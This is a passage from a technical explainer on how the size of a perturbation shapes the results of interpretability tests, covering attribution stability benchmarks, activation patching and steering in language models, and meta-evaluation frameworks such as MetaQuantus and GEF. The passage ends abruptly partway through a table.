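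A model's reasons can also change when its decision doesn't. Suppose an alarm in a cold store uses the higher of two thermometer readings and sounds above 5 degrees. The readings are 6.0 and 5.9, so the gradient attributes the value entirely to the first thermometer. If the first reading drops to 5.8, the alarm still sounds, and the value it uses has changed by only 0.1 degrees. But that value now comes from the second thermometer, so a faithful explanation has to change completely. Neither a filter on the class nor a tight limit on the change in output would exclude this pair of inputs, so an accurate explanation would get a poor stability score.

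### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar built their benchmark, FASS, around the prediction filter. They used photographs from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes with several objects) and CIFAR-10, whose images they enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across. They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They explained the models' predictions with integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

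Each perturbation had one fixed strength, meant to imitate a common condition in real use. The retention rates in the table are averages over all networks and datasets.

| Perturbation | Strength | Condition it imitates | Mean retention | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 15 degrees | hand-held camera | 30.9% | 0–88.1% |
| Sideways shift | 20 pixels | imprecise cropping around an object | 0.1% | 0–0.6% |
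| Brightness | multiplied by 1.5 | change of exposure | 0.8% | 0–9.0% |
| Random noise | 0.15 per pixel | low light | 34.5% | 0–94.4% |
| JPEG compression | quality 40 | limited bandwidth | 1.0% | 0–11.7% |

In their second table, average retention is 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10. The two tables do not seem to agree. Every dataset went through the same five perturbations and four networks, so both sets of averages should have the same overall mean, but the first gives 13.5% and the second 34.6%. The ImageNet figure is impossible if the first table is right, because even a dataset that reached the maximum for every perturbation would average only 40.8%. Leaving ImageNet out of the second table doesn't reconcile them, because the other two datasets average 20.2%.

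The paper also states that every combination of dataset, network, method and perturbation kept at least 553 pairs, but a retention rate of 0.6%, the highest for the shift, would leave only 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet pictures. None of the rates is safe to quote as a fact about these networks until someone recomputes them from the code and the scores for individual images, which are public.

The near-zero retention rate for the shift would be surprising anyway. A 20-pixel shift blackens about 9% of the picture, while a 15-degree rotation blackens about 10% and has a retention rate 300 times as high. So the shift's black border, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest makes the image out-of-distribution, doesn't seem to explain the low rate.

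Low retention on CIFAR-10 and COCO is weak evidence about trained models, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks on either dataset. For CIFAR-10, they kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used enlarged, blurry pictures that the networks had not learned to classify. For COCO, they replaced the last layer with a new one for 80 classes and apparently never trained it, so its predictions would be close to arbitrary and a small change could easily alter them. They acknowledge that fine-tuning would increase retention, and that a better-fitted model might also give more stable explanations.

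For the pairs that passed the filter, FASS averages three comparisons of the attribution maps:

- Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark in the two maps.
- The rank score measures whether the pixels keep their order of importance. It is a Spearman correlation $\rho$ rescaled to $(\rho + 1)/2$, so unrelated maps score about 0.5.
- Top-100 overlap is the number of values among the 100 highest in both maps, divided by the number among the 100 highest in either.

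The first four columns of scores are for ImageNet, and the last two give the overall score on the other datasets.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | FASS, ImageNet | FASS, CIFAR-10 | FASS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
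| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

The methods finish in the same order on all three datasets, and Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin. The overall scores add up only if the rank scores are rescaled correlations. LIME's rank score of 0.58 therefore corresponds to an actual correlation of about 0.16. The correlation is about 0.21 for integrated gradients and about 0.93 for Grad-CAM. For LIME and integrated gradients, then, the order of importance after the perturbation was close to unrelated to the order before it, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar discuss LIME's 0.58 as a sign that it preserves the order comparatively well.

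Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps are coarse. On a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, it scores a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges the result, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A 20-pixel shift moves an object by less than one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar similarly compare the grid to a filter that absorbs local disturbances.

FASS also compares the two maps pixel by pixel without first undoing the rotation or the shift. In a 15-degree rotation, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves about 26 pixels. If a detailed map still highlights the black sheep in its new position, the score falls even though the explanation hasn't changed. Rotating the second map back before the comparison would separate this movement from real instability.

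The missing alignment weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that geometric changes make attributions less stable than changes in light or colour. Excluding LIME, the average FASS scores were 0.497 for geometric perturbations, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for JPEG compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar warn that few shifted or brightened images passed the filter, so the first two averages mostly compare rotation with noise. Each was tested at only one strength, and nothing makes a rotation of 15 degrees equivalent to noise of 0.15. Attributions might well have looked more stable under a rotation of 2 degrees than under the noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest testing rotations from 5 to 30 degrees in future work, which would produce a stability curve instead of a single score.

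### What the filter discards

As the perturbation grows, more predictions change and the filter removes more inputs. The remaining inputs are mostly ones that the model classified confidently, and these may also have the most stable explanations.

In the invented example below, a tester scores the stability of a model's explanation for each of 100 photographs, where 1 means perfectly stable. The model is confident about 60 of the photographs and close to a decision boundary on the other 40.

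| | Small perturbation | Larger perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 confident predictions | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 40 borderline predictions | 0.30 | removed by the filter |
| Retention rate | 100% | 60% |
| Reported average | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The larger perturbation made the explanations of the confident predictions less stable, but the reported average rose because the filter removed the worst cases. A tester can avoid this by averaging only over photographs that pass the filter at both sizes, which gives 0.80 for the smaller perturbation and 0.70 for the larger. That average still ignores borderline cases, such as a loan applicant who was narrowly rejected, and these may be the ones people most want explained.

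Which images pass the filter depends on the model and the perturbation, not on the explanation method. Two attribution methods tested on the same network with the same perturbation therefore use the same images, so the comparison is fair, at least for those images. Different networks or perturbations can leave different sets of images, so the FASS comparison of Grad-CAM with LIME is more trustworthy in this respect than its comparisons between architectures or kinds of perturbation.

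A method that always gives the same explanation gets a perfect score with any filter or radius, because stability formulas compare explanations only with each other. Its max-sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are 0 at any radius, and its ERI is 1. Văduva and colleagues prove that CIES equals 1 exactly when none of the noisy copies changes the explanation, and a constant nonzero explanation always meets that condition. FASS also gives a fixed map a perfect score.

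Increasing the radius can make a stability test favor a less accurate explanation. For $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$ at $x = 0.1$, a method that always returns a slope of 0.5 is as stable as the gradient at a radius of 0.05 and more stable at 0.2. The larger radius includes negative inputs, where the gradient correctly changes from 1 to 0, while 0.5 is wrong on both sides of zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar propose measuring stability and faithfulness together.

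## How large a change should be made to internal activations?

Researchers sometimes attribute a behaviour to a part of the model rather than a part of the input. They may claim that certain layers recall facts, or that one direction in the model's activations represents anger. Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. A language model has a list of them for every token. Each layer reads these lists and adds to their values, and researchers call the running totals the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately.

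Testers usually check such a claim by changing the activations in one of three ways and recording what happens to the output.

| Test | What the tester does | What sets the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random numbers to some activations | The standard deviation of the noise |
| Patching | Copies in activations recorded on another input | How different the other input is, and how many components the tester copies |
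| Steering | Adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength | The strength |

A change that is too large is harder to notice in internal activations than in an image, because a tester can see that a photograph full of black squares is strange but can't tell this by looking at a list of a thousand activations.

### Three standard deviations

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined noise with patching in a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Each prompt went through the model in three ways:

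1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back some of the activations from the clean run.

If restoring one activation makes the model answer "Seattle" again, that activation probably carried the fact. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points at the best layer, the 15th. At the same token, restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

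The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Meng's team chose this level because noise of only one standard deviation lowered the right answer's probability so little that restoring an activation could recover almost nothing. The level then became a convention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), for example, uses noise of 0.094 because Meng's team did. But the number has to change with the model. Meng's team used 0.025 for GPT-J, which has smaller embeddings, so 0.094 would be almost four times as strong there.

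A large effect shows that the noise is strong enough, but not that the model still works normally. If we measure each embedding from the average one and the noise is independent of the word, noise of one standard deviation makes the embedding about $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$ times as long as an ordinary one, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.71. At three standard deviations, it is $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.2$ times as long and the similarity is 0.32. Noise strong enough to hide the word therefore also makes the embedding much longer than a typical one.

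The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its length. Meng and colleagues also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings. This noise had about the same spread as the one-standard-deviation noise that had failed, but its effects were large enough to trace. They were still smaller than the effects at three standard deviations. The noise may have worked partly because it also shifts each embedding by the average embedding.

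### Noise or another word?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the usual noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a related one of the same length, so the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", and the tester looks for the activations that change the model's answer from "Rome" back to "Paris".

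On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, much as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was hardly visible with token replacement, and was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

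Zhang and Nanda also tested prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, a smaller model, completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that do this. The table shows how many of these heads each method found when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured the probability of "Mary".

| Attention heads | Token replacement | Noise |
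|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the name to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John" | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which signal that "John" occurs twice | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name movers, which work against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which respond to repeated patterns | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

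Neither column is close to complete. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the other two names instead, almost every technique found all three name movers. Which tokens are corrupted can therefore matter as much as how they are corrupted.

Noise missed some heads because it damaged more than the information about the name, a problem similar to the confounding caused by black patches on photographs. On ordinary prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement makes them attend to the other name instead, but noise splits their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, this brought the model's preference for "Mary" back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise.

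They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable swap exists, but they do not claim that results from noise are illusory. The two methods differ in more than realism. The embeddings of two unrelated words are about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so the usual noise moves an embedding about twice as far as a swap does. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum also preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark, while noise can erase that too. Some of the extra height of the noise peak may therefore come from layers that identify the subject as a landmark rather than layers that retrieve its city. Repeating the noise test at several noise levels would help to show how much of the difference between the two peaks is due to the size of the noise.

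The size of a change also depends on how many layers are restored, much as the size of a change in an input test depends on the fraction removed. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may compute something together that none of them computes alone, or restoring a whole block may keep out corrupted information that would get past a single restored layer. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak. The evidence for recall in the middle MLP layers therefore supports a claim about a group of layers better than one about any single layer.

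### Small changes that do nothing

The weak effect of one-standard-deviation noise may be part of a wider pattern. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the activations just after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed within certain regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained networks had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign.

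Researchers call these flat regions activation plateaus. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far the plateaus extend in different directions. They rotated the activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. Rotating an activation by an angle $\alpha$ moves it by $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ times its length, so a 10-degree rotation moves it by 17% of its length and a 60-degree rotation by 100%.

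Some directions came from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", whose average difference should represent gender. In Gemma-2-9B, at every angle, rotating towards gender or wealth had more effect than rotating towards a random direction for at least 63% of the 30 texts. On one measure of the response, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single response threshold for all directions, but the weakest directions never reached it and the strongest crossed it almost immediately. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions, set at half the largest response the weaker direction could produce.

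They call the angle at which the response crosses this threshold the plateau-breaking angle. For a mixture of two directions, with $\varphi$ as the mixing angle and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ as the breaking angles of the pure directions, they fitted

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, the model treats a mixture like any pure direction. A higher $p$ means the model is more sensitive to pure directions than to mixtures. Across six language models, directions from matched prompts gave a $p$ of about 2.3, while random directions gave about 2. This difference is small in practice, because if two directions break the plateau at the same angle, an equal mixture of them breaks it at an angle whose sine is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large, which is less than 5% larger at $p = 2.3$.

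Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this as a sign of error correction. In theory, a network that represents more features than it has dimensions must suppress small stray signals while letting real features through. If they are right, plateaus are part of how the model computes. However, their breaking angle does not prove that a plateau exists, because even a response that rises in a straight line reaches half its maximum somewhere. Identifying a plateau requires examining the shape of the whole curve.

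A single small change can therefore make an important direction look irrelevant. Suppose the plateau ends at 20 degrees in one direction and at 40 in another. A test at 10 degrees would suggest that neither direction matters, a test at 30 that only the first does, and a test at 50 that both do. The result at 10 degrees shows only that a change of that size has little effect, not that the direction is irrelevant. A gradient can also make an important direction look irrelevant on the plateau, as it can with a saturated input.

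Plateaus can also help a tester check whether a synthetic activation resembles a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a test that moves real, synthetic and random activations step by step towards a random one, and records the step at which the distance from the unperturbed activations at layer 11 passes 20. If a synthetic activation behaved like a real one, it would sit on a plateau and the distance would pass 20 late.

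### Activations that no input produces

Copying real values does not guarantee a realistic result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two activations. Suppose the natural pairs for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

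Grant and colleagues measured this divergence for three common interventions: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, which searches for the part of the activations that carries a given variable and patches only that part. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues also cite published experiments that multiplied a feature by up to 15.

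Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, a later layer may use only the sign of some activation, so that 3 and 30 have the same effect. Divergence is more serious when the change activates a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can happen. Its score is the sum of three hidden units, and a positive score means class A. On all four natural inputs, two from each class, unit 3 outputs zero. The tester tries to turn class B into class A by adding the average difference in activations between the classes.

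They worked through a strength of 1. The table extends their example to other strengths. Natural inputs from class A score 0.25 and 0.5.

| Strength | First B input, score | Part from unit 3 | Second B input, score | Part from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At strength 1, both inputs change to class A with ordinary scores, but the first changes only through unit 3. Reducing the strength does not help, because on the first input unit 3 switches on at a strength of 2/3, before either of the units class A normally uses. On the second input, the intervention works through one of those normal units at any strength up to 4/3.

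Grant and colleagues then moved the altered first input to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. The score returned to zero, which they take to confirm that divergence had caused the change. But this mixture is the midpoint of the two class-A activations, and the network gives the midpoint a score of zero too. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, which is a problem for a method that steers towards the average.

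The altered activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value, the altered first input stayed in class A until the context value passed 0.75, then switched to class C. A natural input would switch only above 1.25. A tester who tried only context values below 0.75 would have thought the intervention was safe.

They cite 2023 work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues on a related problem with DAS, which involves combining activations that have no effect on the output with others that are normally dormant. In the cold store example, suppose a network has three internal units. Units *a* and *c* copy the temperature, and unit *b* is always 0. The output is $2b + c$, so *a* has no effect, and *b* would have one only if it were not 0. At 1 degree the units are (1, 0, 1), and at 5 degrees they are (5, 0, 5).

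A tester patches the equal mixture of *a* and *b* from the 5-degree input into the 1-degree input. The two inputs differ by 4 in *a* and by 0 in *b*, so patching along the mixture adds half the total, 2, to each. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The test succeeds perfectly, although the mixture plays no part in how the network normally passes on the temperature. A smaller change would not expose the mistake, because patching half as far gives an output of 3, halfway between 1 and 5. Patching *a* and *b* separately would expose it, because neither patch alone changes the output.

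To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained DAS to produce activations close to the average of natural ones that carry the intended values. On artificial data, this lowered the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still produced the intended output more than 99% of the time. On classes left out of training, interventions with more divergence tended to work less well. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

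### How strongly to steer

A steering strength means little without the lengths of the vector and the activations it is added to. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports an experiment that took the difference between GPT-2 XL's embeddings for "Anger" and "Calm" and added it at layer 20. This had at most a very small effect on how angry the text was, and the paper presents the result as evidence that steering does more than insert a word. But activations are much shorter in early layers than at layer 20, so the vector may have been too small. A vector taken just before layer 2 had a much larger effect, though still less than the usual steering vector. Rescaling all three vectors to the same length would separate the effect of size from the effect of content.

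*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report concepts injected into their activations, and varied the strength of the injection. To obtain a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then injected the vector while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model first reported the injection and then named the concept.

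Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Weaker injections succeeded less often and made the model less likely to mention the concept at all. Stronger ones made it mention the concept more, but at high enough strengths its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions became incoherent. Weak injections may therefore fail because the concept has too little influence to notice, and strong ones because it has so much that the model can no longer answer properly.

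A strength of 1 adds roughly the difference that the word makes in an ordinary prompt. Strengths of 2 to 4 worked best, so the successes come from activations that normal text may never produce. They show that the model can report a concept under these conditions, but are weaker evidence about its reports on concepts at natural strength.

Length alone does not explain the results. A random vector had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model detected it, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. This fits the finding that language models are more sensitive to meaningful directions than to random ones.

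A change in the answer also does not prove that the model detected the injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection at strength 2 raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) offers a practical way to find the upper limit. The experimenters showed each model two sentences and disturbed the activations of one, either by adding noise or by dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero. They then asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about dogs. Every model answered perfectly until the disturbance passed a threshold. Within a range below that threshold, the models could also tell which sentence had been disturbed. For Mistral-Small,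 this range was 10% to 52% for dropout and 0.001 to 0.004 for noise. Adding such a question to a steering test takes little work, and a wrong answer is a good sign that the steering strength is too high.

### When the dictionary no longer fits

The directions that testers steer along or delete often come from a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, describes each activation as the sum of a few directions chosen from a list of thousands. A transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP layer. Both learn their directions from activations on ordinary text, so the dictionary can fit poorly when the input is changed.

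*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the misfit by comparing the dictionary's main directions with those of the new activations. If each set contains a single direction and the angle between the two is $\theta$, the measure equals $\sqrt{2}\sin\theta$, and the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the squared activation, which is a quarter at 30 degrees. In a small artificial network, the misfit and the dictionary's reconstruction error both grew as the inputs moved further from the training data.

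The remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), rotates the dictionary towards the new activations and then refits its directions. It doesn't change how strongly each input activates each dictionary feature. Lim and colleagues calculated the faithfulness scores in the table by removing the 32 most important features and computing a normalised form of comprehensiveness, so higher scores are better.

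| Model and dictionary | New text | Original dictionary | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | Prompts that induce false answers | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | Financial filings | 0.667 | 0.809 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | Financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder | Prompts that induce false answers | 0.789 | 0.794 |

These comparisons show how much adapting the dictionary helps on unfamiliar text, but without the same scores on ordinary text, we can't tell how much the shift reduced faithfulness. The gain on Llama, the largest model, is very small.

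Lim and colleagues claim in the paper's ICML abstract that the misfit controls the loss of faithfulness, but their results contradict such a simple link. On GPT-2 Small, rotating the dictionary without refitting it reduced the misfit from 7.63 to 0, yet the faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotation left a misfit of 5.88 but raised the score to 0.85. Their theorem concerns only how much of the activation the dictionary's main directions miss.

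The size of the perturbation may also explain some of the improvement. Removing a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its strength. GAE keeps the strength but can change the direction's length, so removing the same 32 features may change the activations by a different amount. Longer refitted directions could make the output fall further without describing the model any better. Lim and colleagues could check this by scaling both removals to the same length before comparing the scores.

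## How can one check that the test itself responds?

A test that produces a faithfulness or stability score can be faulty in two ways. It can react strongly to trivial changes, or it can fail to register drastic ones, like a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg for everybody.

Minor adjustments to an explanation metric's own settings sometimes change the outcome of an evaluation considerably. *The Price of Freedom* treats this as a vulnerability that someone who wants a particular result can exploit.

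### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a framework called MetaQuantus that looks for both faults. Without known correct explanations, they can't check whether a metric gives the right score. They check instead whether its scores behave sensibly when they change the image or the network by a controlled amount:

1. Score several explanation methods on the original images and network.
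2. Make a minor change, defined as one that leaves the predicted class the same. Their example settings are pixel noise between −0.001 and 0.001, or multiplying every weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.001.
3. Recompute the explanations and score them again. The scores and the ranking of the methods should stay about the same.
4. Repeat with a disruptive change, defined as one that alters the predicted class. The examples are pixel noise between 0 and 1, or a spread of 2 for the weights. The scores should now change, and for the worse.

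Four numbers between 0 and 1 record the result, and the overall score is their average:

$$\text{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\,p_{\text{minor}} + (1 - p_{\text{disruptive}}) + R + W\,\big].$$

Each $p$ is an average p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the scores before and after the change. A p-value near 0 is evidence of a consistent shift. $R$ is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a minor change, and $W$ is the share of explanations whose score gets worse after a disruptive one.

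Hedström and colleagues tried the framework on two deliberately useless metrics. One always returned the same scores, so it scored perfectly for ignoring minor changes and zero for responding to disruptive ones. The other returned random numbers whose average differed before and after the change, and it failed on minor changes. The framework identified both as flawed, but the four numbers for the constant metric still average 0.5. For comparison, a metric that drew random numbers from the same distribution every time would have p-values averaging 0.5. Half of the explanations would get worse, and with three explanation methods, a third of the ranks would match by chance. Its overall score would be about 0.46.

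The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family as ResNet-50, on 206 ImageNet photographs with three explanation methods. The last two columns give the range across the pixel and weight versions of the test.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks kept after a minor change | Scores worse after a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion test) | 0.698 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 |
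| Weight randomisation | 0.697 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.02–0.45 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 |

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drops in output match the attribution scores of the removed pixels. It scored lower than a metric that never responds, and it kept the ranks no more often than chance. Some of this may be because the metric draws new random pixels every time, and running it twice on unchanged images would show how much.

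The pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies inside a box around the object, has the opposite fault. In one of the two versions of the test on MNIST, its four numbers exactly matched those of the constant metric. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the size of the boxes, which cover about 35% of an MNIST image and up to 64%. With a box that large, the highest-scored pixel often lies inside it even when the explanation is scrambled. The pointing game's overall score was higher on digits pasted onto photographs, where the box covers 25% of the image.

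The average also hides a metric that reliably moves in the wrong direction. In one version of the ImageNet test, max-sensitivity got a perfect 1.000 for shifting after a disruptive change and 0.600 overall, even though the change worsened the scores of only 2% of the explanations. One possible cause is that max-sensitivity, as implemented here, divides by the length of the input. Strong noise makes the input longer, which lowers (and so improves) the score even if the explanation changes as much as before.

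The good result for pixel-flipping is suspicious for a similar reason. After a disruptive change, the model no longer predicts the original class, but the metric still tracks that class's probability. If that probability starts at 0.05 instead of 0.9, the area under the deletion curve will probably be small whatever the explanation, and a small area counts as good. Most explanations should then have scored better rather than worse. Hedström and colleagues say they reversed the comparison for metrics on which lower is better, such as the stability metrics. If they did not reverse it for pixel-flipping, the metric passed for the wrong reason. Their public code should show whether they did. Shanklin and colleagues usually define a test's scoring rule so that a higher value favours the explanation, which reduces the risk of such mix-ups.

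The p-values measure how consistent a shift is, not how large, so a tiny shift in the same direction on most images can produce a low p-value. On MNIST, with 1,024 images, a metric that measures the spread of the attribution had a p-value of 0.009 in one version of the test, even though a minor change left every rank the same.

### Where does minor end and disruptive begin?

Hedström and colleagues count a perturbation as disruptive if it changes the predicted class, the same criterion that the prediction filter uses in stability tests. This criterion sets no fixed perturbation size, so even an adversarial change too small to see counts as disruptive.

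In practice they choose noise levels far from the boundary. The two example levels for pixels differ by a factor of 1,000. For a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, the changes would be about 0.2 and 224 units long. The noise that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used to test stability, about 58 units long, falls between them, as do most of the perturbations that testers argue about. A metric that responds gradually across this range would get the same score as one that stays flat for most of it and then jumps.

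Hedström and colleagues found that their results were fairly steady across datasets, networks and sets of explanation methods, but they did not vary the noise level in these checks. They did vary the removal fraction of faithfulness correlation, testing sets of 28 to 128 features with three fill colours. The best setting was 102 features with the average colour, but the differences between settings were small. Large differences would have been surprising, because even 128 pixels are less than 0.3% of a 224 by 224 image.

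### Should the score of a good explanation fall?

MetaQuantus also assumes that a good metric gives a worse score after disruption, which is doubtful for faithfulness when the explanation is recomputed for the disrupted model. For example, the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ has gradient (3, 1). If scrambling changes the weights to −2 and 5, the new gradient is (−2, 5). Each gradient describes its model exactly, so an ideal faithfulness metric would give full marks both times, and MetaQuantus would count that as a failure to respond.

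The tester can break that match by scrambling the weights while keeping the old explanation. The attribution (3, 1) is wrong for the new model, so its faithfulness score should fall.

*SIFT* (2026) builds this requirement into a similar check for detectors of unfaithful reasoning, which judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It tests each detector on changes that preserve the correct verdict and on changes designed to reverse it, and an independent audit has to confirm that the second group does so. It combines the two results with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either result is zero, so a detector that always gives the same verdict gets 0 instead of the 0.5 that an ordinary average would give. This check requires someone to know the correct verdict, and for attributions on a trained network usually nobody does.

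### Comparing two distortions with each other

*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), which does not need a threshold to separate minor from disruptive distortions. Instead, the tester checks whether changes in the explanation align with changes in the model's function. The explanation should barely change if a distortion barely alters the function, and should change a lot if the distortion alters the function a lot.

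The gradient of the linear model passes this kind of test. Changing the weights from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) moves the gradient by 0.1, and changing them to (−2, 5) instead moves it by 6.4. Both times, the gradient moves exactly as far as the weights. A map that stays the same whatever the weights are fails the test.

Real networks are harder to test because steps of the same size can have different effects. For example, a tester who measured distortion by the angle of rotation would wrongly expect the explanation to change as much in the middle of an activation plateau as at its edge. The GEF team consider ignoring this learned geometry a common and serious oversight, and they account for the geometry with ideas from differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces.

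The benchmarks covered text, images and tables, whereas the MetaQuantus experiments covered only attributions for image classifiers. The explainers included local linear approximations, visualisations of what a network responds to, language models that explain another model's output, and sparse autoencoders. This breadth is useful because few tests can score such different explanations on one scale. But without known correct explanations, these benchmarks can't show that the top-scoring explainer is the right one.

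Removing the threshold does not remove the choice of range. Suppose a tester measures alignment by rank correlation, and six distortions give these invented results:

| Distortion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
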